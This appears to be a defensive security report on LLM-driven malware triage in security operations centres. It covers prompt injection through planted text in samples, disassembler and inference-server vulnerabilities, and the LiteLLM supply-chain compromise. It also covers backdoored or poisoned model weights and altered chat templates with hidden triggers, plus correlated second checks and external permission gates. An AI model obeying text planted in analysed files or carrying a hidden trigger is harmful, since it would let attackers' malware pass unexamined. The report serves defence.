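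Published flaws in the connectors for Ghidra and IDA Pro are hard to find, which may only mean that few people have looked. The IDA Pro connector that Talos used includes functions that run any Python code the model supplies, according to AgentJury, a review site for agent tools. These functions are deliberate and labelled unsafe, but a model that can call them has, in effect, a command line. A SOC should disable them for triage.

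Ghidra has had several serious flaws. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-4946* (2026) describes how a malicious program could run commands on an analyst's computer when the analyst clicked one of Ghidra's automatically generated comments. Version 12.0.3 fixed this. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-52751* (2026) describes a flaw in versions before 12.1 that let a malicious project file run code when someone opened it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-52756* (2026) concerns a Ghidra network service that let anyone who could connect to it probe for files on the host.

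Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260515104* (2026) lists nine Ghidra vulnerabilities, including one on Windows that involves links in a program's comments. Such a flaw could matter more with an agent. Talos's prompts told the model to write comments into the analysis, so an agent might copy a dangerous link from the sample into a comment that an analyst later clicks. Combining these two known weaknesses is plausible, but nobody seems to have demonstrated it. More disassembler flaws will probably be found, partly because language models can now search for them. In Calif's *Using IDA to Find Bugs in IDA (with Claude)*, a post written in the model's voice, Claude looks for bugs in IDA Pro after successful attacks on radare2 and Ghidra's server.

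General MCP software also carries risks. In 2025, JFrog disclosed a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that links local clients to remote servers. The flaw could let a malicious server run commands on a client that connected to it. SC Media reports that Backslash Security found hundreds of MCP servers that anyone on the same local network could use without authentication.

Restricting a service to its own machine may not protect it. Oligo Security found that a malicious website could send requests through a developer's browser to MCP Inspector, a testing tool on the same computer, and use it to run commands. An analyst who browses the web on the machine that hosts the connector could be exposed in the same way.

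The connector can also be malicious from the start. Hu and colleagues hid harmful code in 5,727 real tools and found that existing scanners, including VirusTotal, missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. They tested general agents, not SOCs, but a SOC that installs a connector from a public marketplace faces the same problem. It should review the code itself and keep using the reviewed version until someone has checked the next one.

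### Permission decided outside the model

A separate, ordinary program can decide whether each proposed call may run. In the version that Santos-Grueiro tested, the model has to submit a request in a fixed format with the tool's identifier, its arguments, the purpose of the call and the identifiers of the records behind it. The program approves the request only if it passes four checks:

- The tool is on a fixed list.
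- Each argument has the right type and is within set bounds.
- The analyst has granted permission for this kind of action.
- The call stays within limits on resources such as time and memory.

The design offers no general command line, and the sample's text cannot determine which program runs or which network address it contacts. Typed arguments would have blocked the attack on the address-checking tool in the July 2025 study, because a network address followed by a command is not a valid network address. They would not stop the tool from contacting an address that the attacker controls, so the limit on destinations is also necessary.

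Santos-Grueiro tested these checks on the RARE-Bench holdout and then in a loop where the models could run real tools. Both tests also included requests from the analyst, to see whether the program would block legitimate work.

| Result | Holdout | Tool loop |
|---|---|---|
| Planted unsafe actions that the models proposed | 15 of 40 | 0 of 32 |
| Unsafe proposals that the program denied | 15 of 15 | None to decide |
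| Analyst requests that the program allowed | 40 of 40 | 32 of 32 |
| Analyst requests that met the test's criterion for success | 8 of 40 | 6 of 32 |

The holdout result is encouraging because the program distinguished the sample's instructions from the analyst's without error. It denied an action that came from the sample and allowed a matching one from the analyst. The tool loop provides no further evidence about denials because the program had nothing to block there.

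The last row shows that a model with permission to run a tool may still fail to do the task properly. In the tool loop, every analyst request ran, but only six sessions ended with a correct report. In sessions without a special request, 31 of 32 succeeded, both for clean programs and for those with planted text. The reason for the difference is unclear. A SOC should measure completed analyses as well as blocked attacks.

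The program can only approve or deny requests it receives, so it cannot stop planted text from causing the model to skip the network checks. A SOC can reduce this risk by having ordinary software run a minimum set of checks on every file, whatever the model does. Liu and Wang used a similar approach when they moved the choice of log queries outside the model. Planted text can also influence which permitted tools the model calls, so the list should contain only tools whose misuse the SOC could tolerate, and reading a function is much safer to permit than closing an alert.

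Permissions can also be too broad. If an analyst allows uploads to any address for the whole session, a planted request to upload a file may pass every check. Limiting permission to one named action on one sample greatly reduces this risk. In a system with several agents, the program should check each tool call immediately before running it, and should not treat a request from another agent as permission from the analyst.

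### Isolating the analysis machine

A SOC also has to limit the damage if a command does run. If the disassembler has its own machine, as Talos's setup allows, the model's server needs only text from the file, not the file itself. The link between the two machines should require authentication and be closed to all others, because several of the connector flaws gave access to anyone on the local network.

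The analysis machine should have no route to the internet or to the rest of the SOC's network, apart from that link. In the July 2025 study, blocking outbound connections would have stopped the attacker from gaining remote control, although the malware would still have run. This is easier with a local model, since a cloud-hosted model needs a connection to its provider. The machine should also hold no passwords or keys for other systems, so that an attacker who takes it over could steal little beyond the current sample and the notes on it.

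With a disposable machine, the SOC analyses each sample on a clean copy of the machine and deletes that copy afterwards. This removes malware that would otherwise interfere with the next analysis. It also protects the evidence, because an agent that renames functions or adds comments can damage only one temporary copy.

Isolation can hide malicious behaviour and may fail to contain malware. Malware that downloads its main component may do nothing without a network, so the sandbox log could look harmless. A simulated internet service can trigger some of the hidden behaviour, but malware may detect the simulation. If the SOC allows real connections instead, the attacker may learn that someone is analysing the file. A virtual machine shares hardware and control software with its host, and a flaw in either could let malware escape. Nobody seems to have measured how well isolation contains attacks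 on a triage system driven by a language model.

After the SOC deletes the machine, the strings, comments and sandbox messages taken from it remain in the model's prompt, in the report and perhaps in the case archive, where another agent with more powerful tools may read them. The SOC therefore has to keep the untrusted label on every stored copy and apply the same permission checks to any agent that reads one later.

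## Weaknesses in local serving software and model files

Isolating the analysis machine does not protect the computer that runs the model. A SOC with a local model has to secure the inference server, the model file, supporting software packages and stored data. It also has to install patches itself, whereas a cloud provider patches its own servers. In most attacks on these components, the attacker needs access to the server, or needs the SOC to load a model or install a package that the attacker has tampered with, and does not start with a malware sample. The evidence concerns local software and includes real intrusions, although no public report seems to describe one against a SOC's triage model.

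### Who can reach the server

Ollama's local interface has no login, so its main protection is the default setting that blocks connections from other machines. A SOC loses this protection if it runs the model and the disassembler on separate machines. Docker, a common tool for packaging and running server software, can also expose the server. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that Ollama's own Docker example makes the server reachable from other machines, and that Docker's traffic bypasses ufw, a widely used Linux firewall tool. This may be why *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a report by the data security company Cyera, describes Ollama as open to the network by default.

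Cornelißen also reports the latest count of open Ollama servers, which the security company Rapid7 put at 7,675 after scanning the internet on 10 November 2026. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), the list of installed models contained signs of outside activity. For example, 1,817 servers had models that someone had loaded from a bare network address, and 55 had entries with encoded paths to files such as password lists. The entries show what the intruders were trying to get, but do not prove that they succeeded.

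Anyone who can reach an open server can use and copy its models, and load or create new ones. On 1,190 servers, Rapid7 found models with names such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which belong to cloud-hosted models that nobody can download. The models on the servers were probably small ones that someone had renamed. An intruder could use the same access to replace a SOC's triage model with another under the same name, and the pipeline would keep sending it files.

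Other counts vary widely because they measure different things. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 hosts over 293 days, but only about 23,000 of them appeared persistently. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted roughly 10,600 services after removing likely honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that the same search found 1,139 servers in September 2025 and more than 25,000 in April 2026, partly because the search engine had become better at recognising them. Rapid7's lower figure therefore does not show that exposure has fallen.

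None of these counts shows how many of the servers belong to SOCs. A security team is probably less likely than a hobbyist to put its model on the open internet, but a server behind the firewall can still be open to everyone on the internal network. An attacker who controls one employee's laptop could then reach the model meant to detect the attacker's malware.

Local serving software often has weak access control. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026), an article by the security company Intruder, found that many self-hosted AI projects come with authentication switched off. Paganini's *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (2026) describes a scan by Mysterium VPN that found an HTTP login on only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI services. A proxy in front of the server can add the missing login. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) notes that a login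 would not remove bugs from the server, but it would stop strangers from reaching them.

### Requests that exploit the server

In May 2026 Cyera published a serious flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482. A model file lists how many numbers each block of weights contains, and Ollama did not check that figure. If the figure was too high, the server read past the end of the block into adjacent memory and saved the result as part of a new model. An attacker could then make the server upload that model to an outside address.

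In its demonstration, Cyera recovered other users' prompts, the system prompts of other models, and environment variables, which are settings that often contain access keys. In a SOC, the same memory could hold the triage prompt and the evidence from recent cases. A malware author who obtained the prompt could tailor a cover story to it. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must be able to send requests to the server but needs no password. A sample that the pipeline turns into text cannot trigger the flaw, because the sample never reaches the part of Ollama that loads models.

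Version 0.17.1 fixes the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026). Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February, and Ollama shared a fix on 25 February, but the CVE record did not appear until 1 May, about nine weeks after the fix. A SOC that installs only updates with a published security warning would have stayed vulnerable throughout that time.

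vLLM had a flaw that could give an attacker control of the whole server. GitHub's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026), a copy of the project's own advisory, describes how a malicious video address, sent to a model that accepts video, could lead the server to run commands. An API key, the usual password for such a server, did not prevent the attack, because the attacker could use another route into the server. Versions from 0.8.3 up to the fix in 0.14.1 are affected.

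The video attack combines two bugs. One, in the image decoder, lets an attacker overwrite memory, but the attacker has to know where things are in memory, which the operating system randomises. The other reveals a memory address in an error message. This cuts the number of possible locations from 4 billion to about eight, according to an estimate in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

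A malware sample acting alone would be much more likely to crash the server than to take it over. A triage pipeline might extract images from a suspicious document and send them to a model that can read them, but the error message would go back to the pipeline, not to the malware author, who would still have to guess among billions of locations. A crash is still a problem if the system fails open, so a SOC that does not need image or video input should disable it.

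Another vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-62164, affected versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0. According to OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, anyone with access to the affected interface could send data that crashed the server when unpacked, and could possibly run code there. A pipeline that sends the sample as ordinary text does not use this kind of input. Two Cybersecurity Help bulletins, *Multiple vulnerabilities in vLLM* and one other, describe two further flaws of this type that allow code execution, but they affect only servers with optional add-ons for moving cached data between machines. A SOC with one graphics processor would have no reason to install these add-ons.

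Text from a malware sample passes through the tokenizer, which splits it into tokens. In 2025 the developers of llama.cpp fixed a tokenizer flaw, CVE-2025-52566, that let manipulated text overwrite the server's memory. An attacker could in principle put such text in a sample without any other access to the SOC. However, the flaw came from a size check that failed at very large numbers, so an attack would presumably need more than two billion tokens. Any reasonable limit on prompt length would block it, but a future tokenizer flaw might need less text.

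### Model files that run code

Many older models come in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding data in memory, and those instructions can call Python functions, so just opening the file can run a program. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models with malicious pickle files on Hugging Face, the main public site for open-weight models. The files opened a connection to an attacker's server, and Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged them.

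Newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF do not run Python code when a server opens the file. Safetensors files hold only numbers and short descriptions, while GGUF, the format that Ollama and llama.cpp use, adds settings and a prompt template. The software that loads these files can still have bugs. In llama.cpp, CVE-2025-49847 allowed an oversized vocabulary entry in a GGUF file to overwrite memory. LeakIX warns that if a bug like this lets an attacker write files, and the server runs with full administrator rights, the attacker can quickly take over the machine. Running the server under an account with few rights reduces this risk and takes little effort.

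Some models also come with Python files, for example to define an unusual architecture. vLLM has a setting that is supposed to stop the server from running this code unless the operator allows it, but four flaws let the code run anyway.

| Flaw | Fixed in vLLM | How the model's code could run |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | 0.11.1 | The model's configuration pointed to code in a second repository |
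| CVE-2026-22807 | 0.14.0 | vLLM loaded modules named by the model without checking the setting |
| CVE-2026-27893 | 0.18.0 | Two files in vLLM overrode the operator's refusal |
| CVE-2026-41523 | 0.22.0 | The safety check was an assertion, which Python can skip |

The first flaw required no action from the victim beyond loading the model (OSV, 2026). In the second, the code ran as the server started, according to OSV's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* (2026). NVD notes that the third could be exploited even if the operator had explicitly refused outside code. Any attacker who publishes a malicious model on Hugging Face could exploit the fourth, although the SOC would still have to load the model (NVD, 2026).

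A SOC that installed vLLM 0.14.1 to fix the video flaw would still have had the last two flaws in the table, so relying on this setting as the main protection is risky. A SOC needs only a few models, so it can choose model files that contain no code, download them on a separate machine and copy them to a server that cannot fetch anything itself. A malware sample cannot trigger any of these flaws unless it is itself a model file. Analysts should never load such a sample on the triage server.

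### Altered chat templates

A chat template, which usually comes with the model file, is a small program the server runs to join the instructions, the analyst's question and any tool output into a single prompt. It can also add text and apply conditions, such as including a sentence only if the input contains a certain word.

Someone who alters a model's chat template can add hidden instructions to every request without changing the model's weights. The pipeline's log may show nothing unusual, because the server adds the extra text after the pipeline has sent the correct prompt. An instruction could also stay inactive until a particular string appears, which would let a malware author activate it by putting that string in a sample.

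*NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) reports that the security company Oasis Security found a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents. NemoClaw's setup for Ollama on Windows opened the model server to the network. A malicious web page could then reach the server through DNS rebinding, in which a website changes the network address behind its name after the page has loaded. The browser sends the page's next requests to a machine on the user's own network while treating it as the same website.

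These requests gave the page full access to Ollama, including the ability to rewrite a model's template. Instructions hidden in the template then remained in every later conversation and were not visible to the agent software. Cross describes no real attack that used the flaw. A sample could not trigger it during ordinary triage, but an analyst might by opening a web address from the sample in a browser that can reach the model server.

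An attacker can also use a template to attack the server directly. In 2024 a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, ran templates without restricting what they could do (CVE-2024-34359). A malicious model file could therefore run commands on the host as soon as the server applied its template. The fix runs templates in a restricted environment, which blocks these commands, but a template can still add misleading text to the prompt.

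Altered templates are much easier to detect than altered weights. A template is usually short enough for a person to read, and a SOC can compare it with the version the model's developer published. It should repeat the comparison whenever the server starts, because the NemoClaw attack changed a model that was already installed.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use many cloud-hosted and local models through one interface. A SOC might install it to switch between Ollama and a cloud provider, and the same machine would then probably hold access keys for several services.

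In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. Through Trivy they obtained a token for publishing LiteLLM releases. The malicious releases collected passwords, keys and files during installation and sent them to an outside server. The attackers also added similar malware to another package, telnyx.

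The first user reported LiteLLM after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the releases 2 hours 32 minutes after their upload. By then, users and automated systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times in 2 hours 32 minutes. It concludes that 40 to 50% of installations automatically took the newest version. There were probably fewer affected machines than downloads, since automated systems often install the same package repeatedly. PyPI does not say whether any of the victims were SOCs.

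A SOC was exposed if it installed or updated the package during those two and a half hours. The attackers did not need access to the victims' networks, and no malware sample was involved. PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version and hash of each package so that new releases are not installed automatically. It also suggests waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release. Either measure would have protected a SOC that already had an older, clean version.

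A waiting period also delays security fixes, and three days can matter for an inference server. PyPI advises combining the waiting period with a scanner that lets urgent fixes through. Automatic updates are not always safe. The Hacker News reports two flaws in the update mechanism of Ollama's Windows program that an attacker could combine to run code that survives a restart. The security company Striga reported the flaws in January 2026 and published them 90 days later, when they were still unpatched. For a server this important, a SOC would do better to test each update on another machine and install it by hand.

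### Altered and poisoned weights

Even if all the software is secure, an attacker may have planted behaviour in the model itself. The attacker can alter a finished model's weights and publish the altered copy, or poison the developer's training data. In either case, the file contains only numbers, with no malicious code for a malware scanner to detect.

In *PoisonGPT*, a 2023 demonstration, the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model, to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon. It then uploaded the result to Hugging Face under a name almost identical to the real developer's. On a standard test, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary benchmark would probably not reveal a model that misjudges only one malware family.

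The second method requires less access than one might expect. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document paired a short trigger phrase with meaningless text. An attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish when the prompt contained the phrase but wrote normally otherwise.

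The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it needed no more poisoned documents. For that model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Larger models would be harder to attack if attackers had to poison a fixed share of the data. Because the number is fixed instead, one person could publish enough documents on the web, although the attacker cannot be sure that a developer will collect them.

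Producing gibberish is much simpler than labelling one attacker's malware as benign while judging everything else correctly. Souly and colleagues caution that they do not know whether the result holds for more complex behaviours or for larger models. A developer's later training might also weaken the effect. Gibberish would still be useful to an attacker in triage, because a malware author who knew the trigger could put it in every sample and the model would return no usable verdict. A SOC that escalates every failed analysis would already be protected against this version of the attack.

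No one seems to have found a widely used open-weight model with a planted weakness in malware analysis, but such a weakness would be very hard to notice. An attacker could also gain more from planting one because there is little variety among local models. SentinelLABS found that three model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, dominated the exposed Ollama servers by every measure it used.

### What a hash or signature proves

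A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If the hash of a downloaded model matches the one its developer published, the SOC almost certainly has the same file. A digital signature also shows that someone with the developer's private key approved the file. These checks would detect a copy altered after release, including one with a changed template if the hash covers the template.

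Neither check tests how the model behaves. A developer who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned documents would still sign it. The edited model in *PoisonGPT* would have matched its own published hash, because the problem was who had published it. The attackers in the LiteLLM case used a genuine publishing token, so the malicious package would have matched the hash listed on PyPI. A hash helps only if it comes from a version that the user already has reason to trust.

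PyPI also offers attestations, which are signed records of how a project published a release. With these, a user could notice that a new release did not come from the project's usual process, which would have been a useful warning in this case. But an attacker who takes over that process would also get a valid attestation.

Many SOCs will run a reduced-precision copy of a local model. Four-bit formats made up 72% of the precision formats SentinelLABS observed. Often someone other than the original developer has converted the model, and the converted file's hash cannot match the original's. A SOC can avoid trusting this third party by downloading the developer's weights and converting them itself.

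Converting a model can also change its behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can train a model to behave normally at full precision but produce insecure code after conversion to GGUF. A SOC should therefore test the exact file it plans to run, not only the original. It can then record that file's hash and refuse to start the server if the hash changes.

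Testing can miss a planted weakness. If a model mislabels only samples that contain one secret phrase, the SOC could test it on 100,000 old samples and see no errors from this cause, because none of them contains the phrase. Using models from different developers reduces the chance that they all share the same planted weakness, but the same cover story could still mislead all of them.

### Past samples in notes, archives and training data

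A SOC can also contaminate its own system with text from the samples it analyses. Unlike most server flaws, this may require only a malware sample. For example, a false claim from a sample can be saved in notes and reappear in a later case.

Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an old note that assigns a program to a malware family and lists its remote-control function as confirmed. The claim may have come from a planted string, but a later search may return the note without the string, the file or any record of the first model's uncertainty.

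The best protection is to store a claim's status and origin with the claim. In Santos-Grueiro's test of stored notes, the models reread the notes either with their warning labels attached or as plain text. All 16 records kept their warning labels, although the control never had to refuse an unsupported upgrade.

When the models also received new supporting evidence, they confirmed the finding in 11 of 16 cases with the labels and 8 of 16 without them. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, but the labels did not prevent the models from accepting good evidence. The test covered only one round of storage, whereas a claim in a SOC's archive may pass through many summaries over several years.

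A searchable archive also needs protection from direct tampering. Rapid7 found embedding models, which such archives use for searching, on 28% of the open Ollama servers, and suspects that many of these servers were connected to internal document collections. Anyone who can write to such a collection can plant a false note without sending a sample, so the triage model should not have unrestricted permission to add entries.

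Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on an organisation's own examples, can make contamination permanent. A SOC might fine-tune a small local model on its past samples and verdicts. If a cover story once led the model to label malware as benign, and nobody corrected the verdict, the next model will learn to treat that story as a sign of harmless software.

An attacker could achieve something similar even if the SOC labels every training file correctly. The attacker could send the SOC many harmless programs that share an unusual phrase. A model trained on them may learn to associate the phrase with benign files, and might then label malware containing it as benign. Nobody seems to have tested this on a triage model, and the attacker would have to know or guess that the SOC trains on the files it receives.

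A large archive may not dilute poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase appeared. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. The task was very different from labelling malware, but the result is a reason not to rely on the archive's size for protection.

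A SOC that wants to fine-tune a model should use only verdicts confirmed by an analyst or by evidence from outside the model. It can also limit how many examples come from one sender or one group of similar files. Each training example and stored note should carry the identifier of its original sample, so that the SOC can find everything derived from a file that turns out to be deceptive. The SOC can easily delete a note, but it can't reliably remove one example from trained weights. It would have to retrain from a clean copy of the model, if it has kept one.

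## From a wrong model verdict to a closed alert

A wrong verdict causes harm only when the SOC acts on it. A SOC can use the model's verdict to sort the alert queue, close alerts without human review, or advise an analyst who then decides. Most available measurements come from cloud-hosted models or from open-weight models that researchers accessed through a provider, not from models running on a SOC's own hardware.

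### Ranking the queue

When a SOC sorts files by label, malware can escape examination even if the model never calls it benign. Suppose analysts can examine 60 files a day, and one day the model labels 20 files malicious and 80 suspicious. The analysts examine the 20 labelled malicious first, which leaves time for 40 of the others. Malware labelled suspicious therefore has only an even chance of being examined that day. Automatic responses often depend on the label too. A SOC might isolate a laptop if a file is labelled malicious but only open a ticket if it is labelled suspicious.

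An attacker can cause such a downgrade, as Choi and colleagues did with their cover story, but it also happens by chance. In the *MARS* experiments, Choi gave several models the same evidence ten times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label in all ten runs for only 5 of 15 malicious Windows programs, and GLM-5.2 did so for 6. The models were much more consistent about whether to raise an alert, so much of the variation was probably between "suspicious" and "malicious". A SOC that treats those two labels very differently would sometimes handle the same file differently from one day to the next.

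### Closing alerts without a person

When an alert closes automatically, no analyst checks the model's verdict, so a mistake can go unnoticed. In Canale's simulated pipeline, a "benign" answer with a confidence of 0.7 is enough to close an alert. The SOC can't know how reliable that score is until it has compared the model's scores with the correct answers for its own past files. Even if the scores are accurate, three in ten of the alerts closed at exactly 0.7 would be closed wrongly.

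Vendors say more about analysing files automatically than about closing alerts automatically. CrowdStrike advertises an agent that investigates every suspicious file without human intervention, but that claim does not cover who may dismiss the alert.

A system whose malicious verdicts are reliable enough for blocking files can still miss too much malware to be a good basis for closing alerts. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a cloud system that maps a program's structure with Ghidra and a similar tool, uses a language model to analyse the functions, and then gives a verdict. In a 2025 test on nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify, almost nine in ten of the files it flagged were malicious, but it found only about a quarter of the malware. A SOC that closed every alert Project Ire did not confirm would have missed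 about three quarters of the malware in that set.

### Errors that need no attacker

Choi's main experiment measured miss rates for six models that labelled files directly. Nobody had altered the files to deceive a language model. In the table, a miss is any malicious file that the model did not label as suspicious or malicious, including files for which the request failed.

| Model | Windows malware missed | Linux malware missed | Harmless Windows files flagged |
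|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14 of 300 (4.7%) | 121 of 298 (40.6%) | 31 of 297 (10.4%) |
| Gemma4-31B | 70 of 300 (23.3%) | 42 of 298 (14.1%) | 5 of 297 (1.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45 of 300 (15.0%) | 80 of 298 (26.8%) | 7 of 297 (2.4%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 25 of 300 (8.3%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) | 3 of 297 (1.0%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 of 300 (3.3%) | 31 of 298 (10.4%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 300 (0.7%) | 15 of 298 (5.0%) | 55 of 297 (18.5%) |

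Of the models Choi tested, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma4-31B would be the easiest for a SOC to run on one graphics processor, although Choi used both through a cloud service. GPT-OSS-20B did well on Windows malware but very poorly on Linux malware, so a SOC that tested it only on Windows samples would greatly overestimate its value for Linux servers. A SOC could catch misses caused by failed requests by escalating every failure. Failed requests accounted for 28 of Qwen3.5-397B's 31 Linux misses, but only 10 of GPT-OSS-20B's 121.

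These rates may overstate the models' ability to analyse code. Choi also trained a simple classifier on each file's processor type, size, randomness, packing and signature, with no information about what the program does. On Windows files it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malicious and on harmless files) of 93.6%, slightly above the models' mean of 92.4%. One reason is that 88.3% of the 32-bit Windows programs in the collection were malicious, against 14.3% of the 64-bit ones. The classifier had the advantage of training on this collection, but its score shows that a model could get many of these files right without understanding their code.

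Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, tested that understanding more directly. Nine models analysed two small programs through IDA Pro, five times each, and an automated grader checked their reports for seven findings that human analysts had also tried to make. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3 came close to the best human analysts on both programs. The other six were less consistent. They included Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B, the only two models that fit on a single graphics processor. The programs were not malware, and the open-weight models ran on a provider's servers.

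The weaker, open-weight models improved substantially when Doria and colleagues gave them richer versions of the code, such as the complete decompiled program in one piece, while the frontier models did not change significantly. A SOC can therefore reduce some errors without changing its model, if the program fits in the model's context window. Even a million-token window was too small for the decompiled code of 1.9% to 39.1% of real programs, depending on the group they came from. The strongest agents rarely returned to a function they had already read, whereas the human analysts did so repeatedly. The agents might therefore leave an early misreading uncorrected, though Doria and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

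Errors in the tools can also lead a model to report capabilities that a sample does not have. While building its system for macOS malware, SentinelOne saw an agent report a nonexistent "download" command because one decompiler had produced misleading output. In another test, an agent mistook ordinary text from the Go programming language for the Tor address of an attacker's server. Mistakes like these make a file look more dangerous than it is, and can lead a SOC to search its network for traffic to a server that does not exist.

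### What a second check is worth

A common safeguard against all these errors is to require a second check before an alert closes. The second check helps less if it misses the same files as the first.

In an example with invented figures, a SOC receives 10,000 files a day, of which 100 are malicious. Each check misses 20% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The SOC closes an alert only if every check classifies the file as benign.

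| Arrangement | Malicious files closed | Harmless files left for review |
|---|---|---|
| The model closes alerts alone | 20 | 495 |
| Second check with independent errors | 4 | 965 |
| Second check that errs on the same files | 20 | 495 |

If the second check's errors are independent of the model's, it misses 20% of the 20 malicious files that got past the model, which leaves 4. If it misses the same files as the model, all 20 get through.

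Real checks usually fall somewhere in between. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two checks' misses, the share of malware that both miss is

0.2 × 0.2 + *ρ* × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*

At a correlation of 0.5 this is 12%, so the SOC closes 12 malicious files a day and loses half the benefit it expected. A SOC can estimate the overlap by running the second check on malware that the model has missed. If the check misses about 20% of those files, the errors are close to independent. If it misses nearly all of them, it adds little.

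An independent second check also leaves 470 more harmless files for review each day, which few teams could handle, so it needs a low false-alarm rate as well as different blind spots. The 4% is an average over 100 different pieces of malware. If an attacker finds one file that passes both checks and sends copies of it to everyone, the SOC will miss every copy.

### MARS and its fixed formula

MARS can also use a fixed formula to calculate the verdict from claims that the model lists. Each claim has a category and a severity from 1 to 5. For each claim, the formula multiplies the category's fixed weight by a severity factor, which ranges from 0.55 at severity 1 to 1.5 at severity 5. It then adds up the results.

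Suppose the model lists suspicious use of Windows functions (weight 2.2) at severity 4, where the factor is 1.25, and a way of surviving a reboot (weight 2.0) at severity 3, where it is 1. The score is

2.2 × 1.25 + 2.0 × 1 = 4.75

For Gemma4-31B, a score below 2.1 counts as benign and a score of 4.2 or more counts as malicious, so this file, which scores 4.75, is classified as malicious. If the model also lists a sign of legitimate software, such as a known publisher, at severity 3, the score falls from 4.75 to 3.25 and the file is classified as suspicious. Choi set the benign boundary separately for each model, using 197 other files. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the boundary is 6.1, so a score of 4.75 would count as benign.

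The formula was less accurate overall than asking for the label, and whether it missed more or less malware depended on the model. With Gemma4-31B on Windows files, it cut the missed malware from 70 files to 10 but raised the number of harmless files flagged from 5 to 82. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the missed malware rose from 2 files to 127. Choi also tested a version with fixed rules and no language model, which flagged 40 of 300 harmless Linux programs and none of the 298 malicious ones, so a SOC still has to test rules even though they are predictable.

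The formula gives a verdict that people can trace to particular claims and revise. After a mistake, the SOC can change a weight and rescore its whole archive without calling the model again. Choi recomputed 9,456 stored verdicts, including those from two models that the provider had withdrawn, and every one matched. But only 49.5% of the labels stayed the same under the somewhat different formula that MARS uses by default, so a reproducible verdict can still depend heavily on the choice of weights.

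The formula also cannot detect what the model leaves out. Choi added instruction-like text to the stored evidence for a smaller set of files. Averaged over three models, the detection rate did not clearly change. Yet with the formula, Gemini 2.5 Flash no longer raised an alert for 28 of the 44 malicious files it had previously flagged, compared with 5 of 75 for Gemma4-31B and none of 64 for GLM-5.2. Choi did not build the text into working malware and used the same wording for every file, so an attacker who adapted the wording might suppress more alerts.

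The model supplies everything the formula adds up, so the formula is not an independent check on the model. MARS has an optional second pass in which a model compares each claim with the evidence and marks it as supported, hypothetical or unsupported. Choi warns that the two passes may make correlated errors, since both use the same model family and much of the same text. Because the experiments kept these marks out of the score, their results do not show whether the second pass would prevent wrong verdicts.

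In MARS, a single fault left eleven malicious files without a usable answer from any of the six models, with or without the formula. The software that collects the evidence limited the number of strings but not their length, and produced up to 25.2 MB of text for a single file. Adding another model as a check could not have helped, because every model received its evidence from the same collector.

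### SentinelOne's consensus system

In SentinelOne's system, published in March 2026, four agents with different tools review one another's findings. They work in a fixed order, one each using radare2, Ghidra, the decompiler Binary Ninja and IDA Pro. Each agent receives a table of the findings so far, agrees or disagrees with each one based on its own tool's output, and adds anything new. The prompts tell the agents to be highly sceptical, and rejected claims stay in the table with the reason for rejection. In a second round, the agents review one another's claims in a different order, and the IDA Pro agent gives the final verdict. A separate agent then writes the report, citing a program address and a piece of code for every capability.

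A script extracts each tool's complete output before these agents start, so they do not choose what to look up, as the agent in the Talos setup does. This matters because an agent that picks its own queries may never query the code that matters. Extracting everything first should also make it harder for planted text to steer an agent away from part of the file. At first, the scripts reported success even when a tool had failed, and the agents drew nonsensical findings from empty files. The scripts now report the failure.

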